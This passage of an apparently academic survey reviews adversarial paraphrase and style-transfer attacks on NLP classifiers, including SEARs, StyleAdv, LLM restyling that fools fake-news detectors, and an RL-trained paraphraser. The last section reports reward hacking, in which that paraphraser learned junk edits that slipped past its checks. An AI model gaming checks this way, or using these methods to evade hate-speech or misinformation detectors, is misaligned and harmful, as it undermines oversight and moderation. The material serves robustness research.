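The extra question mark turned 202 correct answers into wrong ones. In the Rhine example, the paragraph gives the population of Cologne as more than 1,050,000, so the model picked a number from the wrong part of the text. The four visual rules together flipped more than 10% of predictions.

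These percentages understate how fragile the models are on the sentences a rule changes. Nie (2019), in a reading-group post on *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, points out that the denominator is all correct predictions, including those on sentences the rule leaves alone. If only 2.2% of the questions contain "color", a flip rate of 2.2% means that the British spelling breaks the model every time. The published figure measures how much damage a rule does on this dataset, so it would change on one with more or fewer questions about colour.

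The training data plausibly explains some of the failures. The visual model's training questions all began with "What", "Where", "When", "Who", "Why" or "How", so it had never seen a "Which" question. Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that the trouble with "colour" comes from American data.

The errors exposed by the sentiment rules may have a similar cause. Changing "movie" to "film" turned some negative predictions positive, and changing "film" to "movie" did the reverse. The classifier, fastText, averages vectors for words and word pairs, so a word that is more common in favourable reviews makes any sentence look more favourable. Ribeiro and his co-authors also trained it on Rotten Tomatoes reviews and tested it on IMDB sentences, because such changes of source are common in practice. Some of the errors may come from that mismatch.

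### Against crowd workers and experts

The first user study tested whether people could find such rewrites themselves. For each of two tasks, Ribeiro and colleagues took 100 inputs that the model got right. Three crowd workers per input each had ten attempts to reword it so that the prediction changed, with immediate feedback after each attempt. Each worker then chose the successful rewrite closest in meaning to the original. In a second condition, the program submitted its highest-scoring SEA. In a third, workers chose the closest in meaning from the program's top five.

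At least ten other workers then rated how similar each rewrite was to the original on a scale from 1 to 5. A rewrite counted only if the median rating was 4 or higher.

| Task | Crowd workers | Program's top choice | Workers choosing from the program's top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual question answering | 34% | 36% | 45% |
| Sentiment | 25% | 26% | 33% |

People had already judged the meaning, so these are close to valid success rates, measured directly instead of estimated by multiplication. Each task had 300 comparisons but only 100 different inputs, so the one- or two-point gaps between the program and the workers are too small to matter. Having a person choose gave a larger gain, which means the top-scoring rewrite often failed when one of the next four would have worked.

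About a third of the time, either the program or the crowd workers produced a valid rewrite, but not both. At least one succeeded in 52% of the comparisons on the visual task and 41% on sentiment.

People also changed more characters than the program did, an average of 18 in the visual questions and 43 in the reviews, compared with 6 and 9. The program turned "Where are the men?" into "Where are the males?", whereas a worker turned "Where is the blue van?" into "What is the blue van's location?" Iyyer and colleagues' round-trip translations also tended to keep the sentence structure, and the score used here reinforces that tendency.

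The second study compared the program's rules with rules written by 26 experts, who were students, graduates or professors with at least one graduate course in machine learning or language processing. The experts could test search-and-replace rules on the validation data, see how many predictions each rule broke, and submit up to ten. Then they reviewed 20 of the program's rules for each task and accepted those that kept the meaning. If an expert accepted more than ten, only the first ten counted.

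The experts' own rules flipped 3.0% of correct predictions on the visual task and 3.3% on sentiment, while the rules they accepted from the program flipped 14.2% and 10.9%. Combining the two sets raised these figures only slightly, to 15.7% and 12.5%. Reviewing the program's rules also took less time than writing new ones, at 10 minutes against 17 on the visual task and 5 against 13 on sentiment. The same experts judged both sets, so an expert who was lenient about whether a rule preserved meaning could have been lenient with both.

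### What the automatic score lets through

On average, the experts accepted 17.32 of the 20 sentiment rules but only 8.69 of the 20 visual rules. All of these rules had passed the automatic test meant to guarantee that at least 90% of a rule's rewrites are equivalent.

One rejected visual rule replaced "on" with "in", which improved "What is on the background?" but turned "What is on?" into "What is in?" Another deleted "on" after a verb and left "What are the planes parked?" A third produced "Where is the water bottles". Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that the score doesn't penalise changed prepositions enough and favours common words.

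Mallinson and colleagues compared the underlying translation model's probabilities with people's ratings of 26,455 paraphrase pairs, mostly words and short phrases. The best version, which translated through German and Czech, had a correlation of 0.53 with the ratings. This beat an earlier paraphrase database's 0.41 but is far from perfect agreement.

The selection step makes the problem worse, because a greedy search for rules that flip the model's prediction favours rules that change the correct answer. The score could be accurate for the large majority of candidate rules and still be wrong for half of the top 20.

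Whether a rule is acceptable also depends on the task. A preposition can decide the answer to a question about a picture, but changing "is" to "was" in a review rarely affects whether it is favourable. "Ray Charles was legendary" differs in meaning from "Ray Charles is legendary", but the experts who accepted this kind of rule were probably judging whether the opinion stayed the same. The sentiment rules also had fewer part-of-speech slots, so their effects were easier to predict.

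The acceptance rates probably understate validity, the share of individual rewrites that keep the meaning, because an expert can reject a whole rule over a few bad rewrites. In 2019, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues measured individual rewrites on another task in *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems*. They applied SEARs to short factual claims that a system must check against Wikipedia, then inspected about 100 rewritten claims per set of rules. They counted a claim as correct if it was grammatical and still had the right label.

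| Source of the claims | Average error of six systems | Claims that were correct | Error × correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original claims, unmodified | 44.8% | 97.0% | 43.5% |
| SEARs mined from 9,999 claims | 57.8% | 62.5% | 36.2% |
| SEARs mined from 1,000 claims | 53.9% | 55.0% | 29.7% |
| SEARs mined from film reviews | 47.4% | 50.0% | 23.7% |
| 61 hand-written rules | 63.2% | 89.5% | 56.5% |

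The SEARs made the systems err more often, but they spoiled so many claims that the value in the last column is lower than for the original claims. The rules often replaced "a" with "the" or deleted "only", and either change can make a true claim false. Thorne and his co-authors don't describe having people vet the rules first, so this tests the automatic part of the method. The comparison also favours unmodified text, because almost all of it is correct. Still, a person who knew the dataset wrote better rules than the program found.

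Mining rules was also slow. The program must try rules from every sentence on every other sentence, so the number of queries to the victim model grows with the square of the dataset's size. Mining took about a day with 1,000 claims and more than two months with 9,999. Thorne and colleagues also found a flaw in the score while using it for a separate paraphrase attack. Nonsense that repeated the same words could score very high, so they discarded the top quarter of their paraphrases as well as the bottom quarter.

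### What a rule offers that a sentence does not

A developer can review twenty rules in ten minutes, and each rule comes with an estimate of how many predictions it breaks. A rule also suggests a cause. One misread question about a jet could be an accident, but when hundreds fail after "What" becomes "Which", the obvious next step is to look for "Which" in the training data. Adding rewritten examples and retraining removed most of the errors caused by the same rules.

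Once an attacker has a rule, applying it takes no search and no queries to the victim model, so limiting the number of attempts does not prevent the attack. But a fixed rule is easy to block. For example, a program that deletes repeated question marks before the text reaches the model stops the attack that adds them.

Rules also cover fewer kinds of rewording than individual paraphrases can. Search-and-replace can't express "move the last clause to the front", so the syntactic rewrites that SCPN produces have no SEAR equivalent. The method is restricted to sentences because the translation model is inaccurate on long texts. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of ways to explain language models, notes that the rules describe what breaks a model but reveal little about how it reaches its correct answers.

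### Mining rules after SEARs

Some later work kept general rules but relaxed the requirement that they preserve meaning. Li, Vargas and Sakurai (2019), in *Universal Rules for Fooling Deep Neural Networks based Text Classification*, evolved rules that need no information about the victim model, but these rules insert up to four near-misspellings rather than reword the text. *Model Robustness with Text Classification* (2020) collects word swaps that flipped a classifier's prediction. Its list includes "small" → "tiny" but also "first" → "second", which changes the facts.

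In *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020) searched for rewording rules that would work on models they had never queried. They measured how much each synonym swap allowed by a dictionary shifted the combined predictions of six models, averaged over the training data. They then applied the strongest swaps to new texts, changing up to 30% of the words. Across 63 models, this flipped 69.0% of predictions on AG's News and 87.7% on film reviews without any queries. A standard word-level attack flipped 69.1% and 92.0%, using about 176 and 98 queries per text. BERT and its relatives were more resistant, with 33.0% and 58.3% of predictions flipped.

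Their analysis supports the suspicion about "movie" and "film", on the same Rotten Tomatoes data. In those reviews "toilet" was associated with negative labels and "bathroom" with positive ones, although the words mean nearly the same thing. Yuan and his co-authors then built rules from such word counts without using any model, and the rules still flipped 39.6% of predictions on AG's News and 79.0% on film reviews. Much of the weakness therefore lies in the data. These swaps preserve meaning less reliably than SEARs, though. One published example turns President Bush into "Chairman Bush", which keeps the topic label but changes the meaning.

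Ribeiro's later work moved from mined rules towards tests that people design with help from language models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) introduced CheckList, a tool that lets people write tests from templates while a language model suggests words to fill the gaps. In its user study, people with this help found more severe bugs than people working unaided. In AdaTest, from Ribeiro and Lundberg, a language model proposes whole tests and a person steers it. According to *LLM-based NLG Evaluation* (2024), a survey, this made users five to ten times more effective at finding bugs. But *Collaborative Development of NLP models* (2023) used GPT-3 to search a model that AdaTest had already "debugged" and quickly found about five more kinds of bug for each concept tested, so a search that seems complete may still have missed some bugs.

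Language models can also apply known rules that are too loose for search-and-replace, such as "paraphrase this text". Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, collected 191 relations that should hold between a model's outputs when its input changes in a given way. The changes include repeating a question mark, contracting words and translating the text into another language and back. The researchers tested 36 relations on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, using Hermes 2 to write the more complex rewrites. The relations failed in 18% of tests on average, and the one for round-trip translation failed in 16%.

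The researchers checked 937 failures by hand and found that only about 60% were real errors by the model. If that sample is representative, roughly one test in nine exposed a real error. The language model's rewrites still caused false alarms, so the human check is as necessary here as it was for SEARs.

Two 2026 papers go further and describe the rules in words. In *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword claims until fact-checking systems misjudged them, then looked for patterns in the successful rewrites. They found four. A defence based on these patterns, which targets complicated sentences and hedging, cut the attack's success by up to 65%. A language model can follow an instruction such as "hedge the claim", which no search-and-replace rule could express.

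*RewardExplainer* (2026) follows nearly the same steps as the 2018 method but targets a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers, usually to guide its training. The system generated explanations for 50 of the model's preferences, filtered them by testing altered answers, and merged the rest into six likely biases, including a preference for padding and for prestigious-sounding language. Training on data built from those biases made three reward models less sensitive to such superficial cues.

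## Can a change of style fool a classifier?

Style transfer systems rewrite a whole sentence in the manner of some body of writing, such as the Bible, Shakespeare's plays or English tweets. Search-and-replace rules, such as one that turns "What is" into "What's", can't do this. Qi and colleagues built a paraphrase attack called StyleAdv on a style transfer system. On SST-2 it flipped more than 90% of the correct predictions of BERT and two smaller related models, but human judges found that only about half of the sentences that fooled the models had kept their sentiment.

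### What counts as style

StyleAdv uses the system from *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation* (Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer, 2020). They use "style" to mean, roughly, the habits of wording and sentence structure that a body of writing shares, whatever its topic. Their system turns the tweet "yall kissing before marriage?" into the Shakespearean "And you kiss'd before your nuptial?", which asks roughly the same question. If style and content are separate, a sentiment or topic classifier should ignore style, and an attacker can change the style of a text without changing its correct label.

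Krishna and colleagues acknowledge that some linguists think style can't be separated from meaning. Irony and politeness are hard cases. "Just what the world needed, another vampire romance" is a complaint only because of its tone, and a paraphraser that flattens it to "the world needed another vampire romance" turns it into a recommendation. "Shut the door" and "Would you mind closing the door?" make the same request, but a classifier that flags rude messages should treat them differently.

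Tone also matters in ordinary sentiment analysis. Krishna and colleagues' system rewrote a plainly negative tweet ending "I hate itttttt" as a line of romantic poetry ending "I have a sick regard". The poetic line is hard to interpret.

Sentiment can be content in one task and style in another. Some style-transfer research includes turning negative reviews into positive ones. Krishna and colleagues call this attribute transfer and exclude it because it changes the meaning. But *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* (2026) treats an article's sentiment as something an attacker can change to fool a detector, because an angry report and a calm one can be equally false.

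### How STRAP restyles a sentence

Krishna and colleagues' system, STRAP (Style Transfer via Paraphrasing), creates its own matched pairs of sentences in three steps, so it doesn't need existing pairs of, for example, Shakespearean and modern sentences.

The first step strips the style from a sentence by paraphrasing it. The paraphraser is GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, trained further on Wieting and Gimpel's corpus of translated subtitles. Krishna and colleagues kept only 75,000 of the corpus's 50 million pairs, dropping those that shared too many words, kept those words in much the same order, or differed too much in meaning. Training on the remaining pairs taught the model to reword heavily. To check that this removes style, they trained a classifier to recognise eleven styles. It correctly labelled 88.9% of the original sentences and 42.5% of the paraphrases, so paraphrasing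 removed much of the style but not all of it.

In the second step, they train a separate GPT-2 model for each style, called an inverse paraphraser, to undo the paraphrasing. The Shakespeare model is given the plain paraphrase of a line from a play and learns to reproduce the original line.

The third step restyles a new sentence $s$ by running it through both models:

$$\bar{s}^{\,j} = f^{\,j}_{\text{inv}}\big(f_{\text{para}}(s)\big)$$

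Here $f_{\text{para}}$ is the paraphraser and $f^{\,j}_{\text{inv}}$ is the inverse paraphraser for the target style $j$. When Krishna and colleagues skipped the paraphraser on a task that converts between formal and informal English, the share of outputs in the right style fell from 67.7% to 27.5%.

Crowd workers rated 150 outputs per system. When STRAP always chose the most probable next word, they accepted 76% of its outputs as paraphrases on the formality task and 79% on the Shakespeare task. They accepted between 21% and 37% of the outputs from two earlier systems. When STRAP sampled more freely among probable words, its acceptance rates fell to 57% and 54%. An attacker who wants many different rewrites of one sentence needs some of this random sampling.

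Many of the errors start in the first step, when the paraphrase loses meaning that no inverse paraphraser can restore. A machine made of "little straws of carbon" became a machine made of straw. "Knoxville aint for me" lost its opinion when it became "i'm not in Knoxville" and then "i don't know Knoxville". Other errors come from the inverse paraphraser's bias toward its training data. For example, in a rewrite into Shakespearean English, a course at Ray Hubbard became a course at "the house of the Dukedom".

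### Five styles and fifty queries

StyleAdv rewrites each input in the styles of Shakespeare, tweets, the Bible, romantic poetry and song lyrics, then submits the rewrites to the victim model. The attack succeeds if any rewrite changes the prediction. If several do, StyleAdv keeps the one whose sentence vector is closest to the original's. If none does, it changes STRAP's random seed to generate new rewrites in the same styles and tries again, up to 50 queries per input. The attacker needs to see only the predicted label.

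Among the rewrites that flip the prediction, StyleAdv keeps the one most similar to the original. This is a weaker check than requiring a minimum similarity, as Iyyer and colleagues did for SCPN, because when only one rewrite flips the prediction, StyleAdv accepts it no matter how far it has drifted from the original.

Qi and colleagues attacked BERT (110 million parameters), ALBERT (11 million) and DistilBERT (65 million). They ran SCPN against the same models with the same cap on queries.

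| Dataset | Victim model | SCPN success | StyleAdv success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | BERT | 52.8% | 91.5% |
| SST-2 | ALBERT | 60.0% | 95.5% |
| SST-2 | DistilBERT | 64.7% | 96.2% |
| Hate speech | BERT | 6.6% | 51.3% |
| Hate speech | ALBERT | 7.6% | 59.0% |
| Hate speech | DistilBERT | 1.4% | 31.0% |
| AG's News | BERT | 33.0% | 58.4% |
| AG's News | ALBERT | 30.9% | 80.7% |
| AG's News | DistilBERT | 51.0% | 89.5% |

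StyleAdv has the higher success rate in every row. On SST-2, an automatic checker also found about a third as many grammatical errors in StyleAdv's sentences as in SCPN's.

The two attacks may have tried different numbers of rewrites despite the equal cap. The toolkit version of SCPN stops at ten rewrites per input, while StyleAdv can keep sampling until it reaches 50. If SCPN ran that way here, its 52.8% success rate against BERT implies a flip rate of about 7% per rewrite under the simple independence formula, compared with about 5% for StyleAdv, so StyleAdv's lead would come from trying more rewrites.

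The experiment also lacks a control that paraphrases without applying a target style. Sampling 50 plain paraphrases from STRAP's first step alone would show how much of the success depends on the Shakespeare and Bible styles.

### Why hate speech was harder

Both attacks did worst on hate speech. Qi and colleagues guess that abusive words dominate the classifier's decision and that paraphrasing a text's style or syntax rarely removes them. They left this for future work.

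One test would be to delete the abusive words from hateful posts and count how many predictions change. If the guess is right, most predictions would change, and hateful posts without abusive words should be much easier to attack than the rest.

Reporting the success rate separately for each label would also help. If most of the test posts are clean, the attack mostly has to make harmless text look hateful, and a faithful paraphrase would not add a slur. The low rates would then be weak evidence about the case that worries moderators, in which a hateful post passes as clean.

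The guess must also explain StyleAdv's large lead over SCPN on this dataset. STRAP's first step rewords heavily and may drop a slur that SCPN would keep. That would fit the guess, but it would also cast doubt on the successes, because a post without its slur may no longer be hateful. Qi and colleagues ran their human check only on SST-2, so it is unknown whether the rewritten posts are still hateful.

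### Half of the flipped reviews changed sides

Qi and colleagues sampled 200 successful SST-2 examples per method and had three annotators judge whether each had the same sentiment as the original. Validity, decided by majority vote, was 49.5% for StyleAdv and 43% for SCPN, a difference that could be due to chance with samples of this size. It was 3% for a third method, which alters a numerical representation of the sentence and decodes the result.

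Multiplying these by the success rates gives a valid success rate of 45–48% for StyleAdv, depending on the victim model, and 23–28% for SCPN. StyleAdv still has a clear lead, but its rate is far below 90%.

A little algebra shows where a validity near one half might come from. Suppose a rewrite changes the true sentiment with probability $q$, and the classifier misreads a rewrite with probability $e$, independently. With two labels, the prediction flips when exactly one of these happens, so

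$$\text{validity} = \frac{(1-q)\,e}{(1-q)\,e + q\,(1-e)}$$

This equals one half when $q = e$. On this rough model, STRAP spoils the sentiment of a review about as often as the classifier misclassifies one. The formula also implies that validity falls as the victim model improves, since a better classifier makes fewer genuine errors. This, along with the filters Iyyer and colleagues applied to SCPN's output, may partly explain why SCPN's validity was 77% against their LSTM and 43% here.

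Allowing more tries per input makes this worse. If a rewriter reverses the sentiment 3% of the time, an attack with 50 independent tries per input would report success on 78% of inputs even against a perfect classifier. In every one of those cases, the classifier would have labelled the rewritten text correctly.

### The example with the hell houses

Qi and colleagues illustrate the attack with a positive review of a film about hell houses, shows that some American churches stage to frighten visitors away from sin. The review calls the film an eye-opener for anyone unfamiliar with Pentecostal practices and "hell houses in particular". The tweet-style version opens "This eye-opener is for anyone who has no idea", and the classifier labels it negative. Qi and colleagues write that this version keeps the original meaning.

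The tweet version refers to "the theatrical phenomenon of hell", which is a different subject from hell houses. The other four rewrites don't mention hell houses either, and the Bible version leaves out hell altogether. All five styles share STRAP's first step, so the word "houses" probably disappeared there.

The sentiment survives, because "eye-opener" is still praise, so the example is valid by the definition used here even though it fails as a paraphrase. But it is weak evidence that style fooled the classifier. The four rewrites that the classifier got right all say "great eye-opener", while the tweet version leaves out "great" and barely resembles a tweet.

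Bible style can change a sentence much more. In a separate experiment that planted style as a hidden trigger during training, STRAP turned praise for a "stunning lyrical work" into "a mighty work of the lord".

### Restyled reviews without a search

*DecodingTrust* (2023) tested language models on restyled reviews without searching for rewrites that fooled them, which removes most of the selection problem. It rewrote SST-2's 872 development sentences in the style of tweets, Shakespeare, the Bible and romantic poetry. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 88.7% on the originals to 63.1% on the most heavily restyled Bible versions, and GPT-4's fell from 94.4% to 83.1%.

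Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) ran the same test on newer models in *aiXamine*. On the heavily restyled Bible versions, GPT-5 scored 82.9%, slightly below GPT-4's 2023 score, and Grok 4 scored 84.4%. Both did better on tweets, with GPT-5 scoring 93.1% on the lightly restyled versions.

The lack of progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5 suggests that the sentences, rather than the models, limit accuracy. GPT-5 classified 94.5% of the reviews correctly when the only changes were small ones such as misspellings and extra spaces, about 12 points more than when they were rewritten in the Bible style. If most of that gap comes from rewrites that lost the original sentiment, roughly one in ten heavily restyled Bible sentences has the wrong label, and an attacker with dozens of tries would nearly always find one. Having people relabel the sentences would show whether this explains the gap.

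### Language models as the stylist

Attacks have since moved beyond a fixed set of styles. *A Survey of Text Style Transfer* (2024) mentions one that uses style transfer to give an optimisation algorithm more candidates to search. An attacker who uses a large language model can name the style in a prompt and doesn't have to train anything.

In *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, Wu, Guo and Hooi (2023) attacked fake-news detectors by having a language model rewrite fake articles in the style of CNN and real ones in the style of the National Enquirer, a tabloid. The prompt was "Rewrite the following article using the style of" followed by the publisher's name. The model rewrote each article once, with no queries to the detector.

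The study tested 13 detectors on three collections of articles: PolitiFact (politics), GossipCop (celebrities) and LUN (articles from reliable and unreliable sources). The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of a class's items that a detector finds with how often it is right when it picks that class. BERT and RoBERTa, a later version of BERT, were trained on each collection. The other two detectors in the table were given only a prompt.

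| Detector | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 85.0 → 72.3 | 74.5 → 69.0 | 81.0 → 56.4 |
| RoBERTa | 87.4 → 76.2 | 74.1 → 71.0 | 82.1 → 52.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.6 → 42.1 | 56.3 → 39.6 | 80.0 → 59.6 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 63.2 → 33.2 | 53.5 → 25.8 | 71.0 → 32.6 |

These drops are large for a single attempt. The trained detectors lost little on GossipCop, perhaps because true and false celebrity stories sound alike, so style had never helped much to tell them apart.

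Wu and colleagues checked the rewrites with GPT-3.5 rather than with people. They asked it whether an article and its rewrite each supported the other's central claim, and the answer was yes in 86–89% of cases. But this check covered rewrites in an "objective" tone, made to train a sturdier detector, not the CNN and tabloid versions used in the attack. One such rewrite changed the claim as well as the tone. The original states that photos showed a young woman smoking marijuana, while the rewrite has them "allegedly" showing it, a hedge that can make a false claim defensible.

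*A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (Singh, Goyal and Sharma, 2026) tested three small open models, LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, on Wu and colleagues' articles, using a prompt and no training. The attack had four versions, each with a different pair of publishers. Accuracy on the original articles ranged from 59% to 89%. Under the most damaging version it fell to between 31% and 41%, which is worse than guessing, while the models' confidence on LUN stayed near 95%.

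Tone explains most of this. When GPT-3.5 rewrote articles to sound objective or neutral, the models' accuracy and confidence changed little. Sensational or emotional rewrites cut accuracy to 58–83% of its original value. This fits poorly with the idea that fake news can evade detection by sounding respectable, since the rewrites that lowered accuracy made articles sound less respectable.

The overall error rates don't show whether restyling helped fake articles pass as real. On LUN, LLaMA-3 misjudged 13% of the original articles and 63% under the strongest attack. If it called every restyled real article fake, that would account for 50 points on an evenly split test set, and the remaining 13 would match its error rate before the attack. Singh and colleagues leave the breakdown by label to future work. They also want to test the models on another task, such as topic classification, using the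 same rewrites, to see whether sensational prose confuses them in general.

The detectors may also be reacting to a language model's wording, whatever style it imitates. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that fake-news detectors tend to label real news as fake once a language model has paraphrased it. This explanation is less likely for Singh and colleagues' three models, because the neutral rewrites did little harm even though GPT-3.5 wrote those too. It may still apply to Wu and colleagues' trained detectors.

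Neither group asked people whether a true report was still true after being rewritten in the style of the National Enquirer. A tabloid rewrite can exaggerate a report until it is false, and a detector that then labels it fake is correct. These attacks therefore have no valid success rate to compare with StyleAdv's.

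## What happens when the paraphraser is trained to fool the classifier?

SCPN and StyleAdv generate rewrites without any information about the victim classifier and keep those that fool it. Roth and colleagues instead used the classifier during training. They started with a version of T5, Google's text-to-text model, that could already paraphrase, and trained it further with reinforcement learning, which scores a model's outputs and makes it more likely to produce the kind that score well. The score depended on how far a rewrite lowered the classifier's confidence in the correct label.

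*Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model* (Vijayaraghavan and Roy, 2019) had already used reinforcement learning to attack classifiers of film reviews and news. Roth and his co-authors also cite a 2017 attempt in which meaning drifted and models exploited the scoring. They hoped to avoid both problems by starting from a competent paraphraser and giving no reward to a rewrite that failed any of several automatic checks.

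### From a score to a training step

In each pass through the training data, the model writes one paraphrase $x'$ of each text $x$. The loss for that paraphrase is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\big(r(x,x') - b(x) - \beta D_{KL}\big)\,\log \pi(x' \mid x)$$

Here $\pi(x' \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the paraphrase. Reducing the loss makes the paraphrase more probable when the bracketed term is positive and less probable when it is negative. This is a policy-gradient method that does not require the classifier's internal parameters.

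The bracket subtracts two terms from the reward $r$. The first is a baseline $b(x)$, the average reward of the 48 paraphrases of $x$ that the model wrote at the last evaluation. Because of this baseline, a paraphrase has to beat the model's usual result on that text to count as a success, even if the text is easily flipped.

The second is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty, which measures how far the model has moved from the original paraphraser. It compares each paraphrase's log-probability under the trained model with its log-probability under the original, averaged per token (a word or piece of a word). Its weight $\beta$ is 0.4.

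The reward is

$$r(x,x') = \max\big(0,\ \min(10,\ 35 \cdot \delta(x,x') \cdot [f(x)_y - f(x')_y])\big)$$

where $f(x)_y$ is the classifier's confidence in the correct label $y$. The factor $\delta$ is 1 if the paraphrase passes every check below and 0 otherwise.

- A language-inference model gives less than 0.2 probability that the paraphrase contradicts the original.
- The two sentences' vectors have a similarity of at least 0.8.
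- A grammar model gives at least 0.5 probability that the paraphrase is an acceptable sentence.
- The lengths differ by no more than 30 characters.
- The paraphrase does not add a contrast phrase such as "however" at the start or end.

Suppose the classifier is 95% confident in the correct label of a review, and the model writes five paraphrases.

| Paraphrase | New confidence | Checks | Calculation | Reward |
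|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | Pass | 35 × 0.10 | 3.5 |
| B | 62% | Pass | 35 × 0.33 = 11.55, above the cap | 10 |
| C | 10% | Pass | 35 × 0.85 = 29.75, above the cap | 10 |
| D | 10% | Similarity is 0.78 | 35 × 0 | 0 |
| E | 97% | Pass | 35 × −0.02, below zero | 0 |

If the baseline is 2 and the KL term is 0.7, the bracket for A is 3.5 − 2 − 0.28 = 1.22, so A becomes more probable. For D, the bracket is 0 − 2 − 0.28 = −2.28, so D becomes less probable even though it fooled the classifier.

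B gets the same reward as C without changing the prediction, because the reward reaches its cap once the classifier's confidence falls by about 29 points. The paraphraser is therefore rewarded for lowering confidence, and changed predictions are a by-product.

The KL penalty is also weak next to a reward of up to 10. If every token of a 20-token paraphrase becomes ten times more probable than under the original model, the whole sentence becomes $10^{20}$ times more probable, but the penalty is only 0.4 × ln 10, or about 0.9. Preserving meaning therefore depends mostly on the checks.

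### Forty-eight tries per text

Roth and colleagues tested the attack on film-review extracts from Rotten Tomatoes and on Financial PhraseBank, a set of financial news sentences labelled positive, neutral or negative from an investor's point of view. The classifiers they attacked were small models related to BERT. The paraphraser wrote 48 candidates for each test text, and the attack succeeded if at least one passed every check and changed the prediction.

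They compared four ways of generating the candidates. Sampling draws words at random according to their probability. Beam search builds 48 sentences in parallel and keeps the most probable ones. Diverse beam search, which accounts for the other two, splits the 48 into groups and pushes the groups to differ from each other, using six groups for low diversity and 48 for high diversity. The ranges in the table cover two settings for the randomness of generation during training.

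| Dataset and model | Sampling | Beam search | Low-diversity beam search | High-diversity beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes, untrained | 30.6% | 14.5% | 20.6% | 24.5% |
| Rotten Tomatoes, trained | 41.8–46.8% | 85.5% | 43.2–57.7% | 37.3–66.0% |
| Financial PhraseBank, untrained | 20.8% | 11.3% | 13.2% | 21.4% |
| Financial PhraseBank, trained | 72.3–83.6% | 82.4–88.1% | 79.3–79.9% | 76.1–77.4% |

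"Untrained" here means the ordinary paraphraser before reinforcement learning. Beam search was the worst decoding method before this training and the best after it. A likely reason is that the ordinary paraphraser's most probable outputs are near-copies of the input, while those of the trained model are the ones that earned rewards.

Each figure for a trained paraphraser comes from the best of three runs, chosen on validation data, and the runs varied widely. The article's text also gives lower success rates for beam search, 61.9% and 82.0%, without explaining the discrepancy. The gain from training is large with either set of figures.

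The rival attacks were word-level and had to pass the same checks.

| Attack | Rotten Tomatoes: success (queries) | Financial PhraseBank: success (queries) |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 67.7% (52) | 50.9% (72) |
| BAE-R | 65.2% (53) | 60.4% (76) |
| Strongest word-level search | 93.9% (976) | 91.2% (1,331) |
| Trained paraphraser | 85.5% (48) | 88.1% (48) |

The trained model performs nearly as well as the strongest search with a small fraction of the queries per text. It also finds many successes at once, averaging 19.6 of the 48 candidates on Rotten Tomatoes and 27.6 on Financial PhraseBank.

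But the table leaves out the queries used in training. Each pass through the Rotten Tomatoes data produces one paraphrase of each of 2,972 training texts, 48 more of each to update the baselines, and 48 of each of 367 validation texts, or about 163,000 paraphrases in total. If the victim model scores them all, one pass uses about 455 queries for each of the 359 test texts, and training can run for 100 passes. The method therefore suits an attacker who has a great many texts to disguise or a private copy of the classifier.

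The attack also worked on classifiers that sort questions by the type of answer they call for. It succeeded 95.8% of the time against BERT and 97.9% against DistilBERT, compared with 42.2% and 47.4% for the untrained paraphraser.

### Three judges and 41 sentences

Three co-authors judged whether rewrites of 41 Financial PhraseBank sentences kept the original label, without knowing which system had written each one. The trained model kept it in 59% of cases, the strongest word-level search in 50%, and the untrained paraphraser in all of them.

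The untrained paraphraser's perfect record covers only the 18 of 41 sentences on which it succeeded. Those 18 were probably easy to flip with mild rewording. The sample of 41 is also too small to give much confidence that the nine-point gap between the trained model and the word-level search is real.

Roth and colleagues say that the trained model succeeded about eight times as often as the untrained one, which is the ratio for beam search. The judges saw rewrites from low-diversity beam search, for which the ratio is about six. Combining those success rates with the judges' verdicts gives these valid success rates:

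| Attack | Success | Validity | Valid success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained paraphraser | 13% | 100% | 13% |
| Strongest word-level search | 91% | 50% | 46% |
| Trained paraphraser | 80% | 59% | 47% |

Training still more than triples the valid success rate. The 47% figure may be somewhat too low, since the trained model finds many successful rewrites of each sentence.

### How the model got past the checks

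In one published success, the trained model rewrote "The net sales decreased to EUR 49.8 million from EUR 59.9 million" as "Net sales were limited to EUR 49.8 million from EUR 59." The classifier's label changed from negative to neutral.

This rewrite has two faults. "Limited" doesn't mean that sales fell, and the second figure has lost its last digit and its unit. Neither fault makes the rewrite fail a check. Replacing "decreased" with "limited" and leaving out a detail don't contradict the original. Nearly all the words are the same, so the similarity is presumably high. The rewrite is 11 characters shorter, within the limit of 30. An investor who compares the two figures would still see a fall, so the label is arguably still correct, but the sentence is a poor paraphrase.

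Other rewrites change the correct label. The dataset labels as negative a sentence announcing that a company "will reduce a maximum of ten jobs". The trained model rewrote it to say that the company "will benefit from reducing ten jobs" or "will also see success in" doing so. An investor could reasonably call these versions positive, and a classifier that did so would be right.

The model reused phrases like these across many texts. With beam search, all eight published variants of a complaint about a film's "unlikable characters" end in "but there is something" or a shortened form of it. Roth and colleagues had banned added contrast phrases because an early version of the model kept softening reviews with "however" and "nonetheless". The ban evidently did not cover "but" followed by a few vague words.

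During training the model also inserted phone numbers, translated a few words into French, added "but why?" to the end of a sentence and cut sentences short. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on an automatic measure without achieving what it is supposed to represent. Roth and colleagues added the checks on length and contrast phrases in response to such output.

If a check wrongly passes one bad rewrite in a hundred, a paraphraser trained without that check will rarely produce one, but reinforcement learning can make that kind of rewrite the model's usual output. The checks also used small models, because larger ones would have slowed training and taken too much memory.

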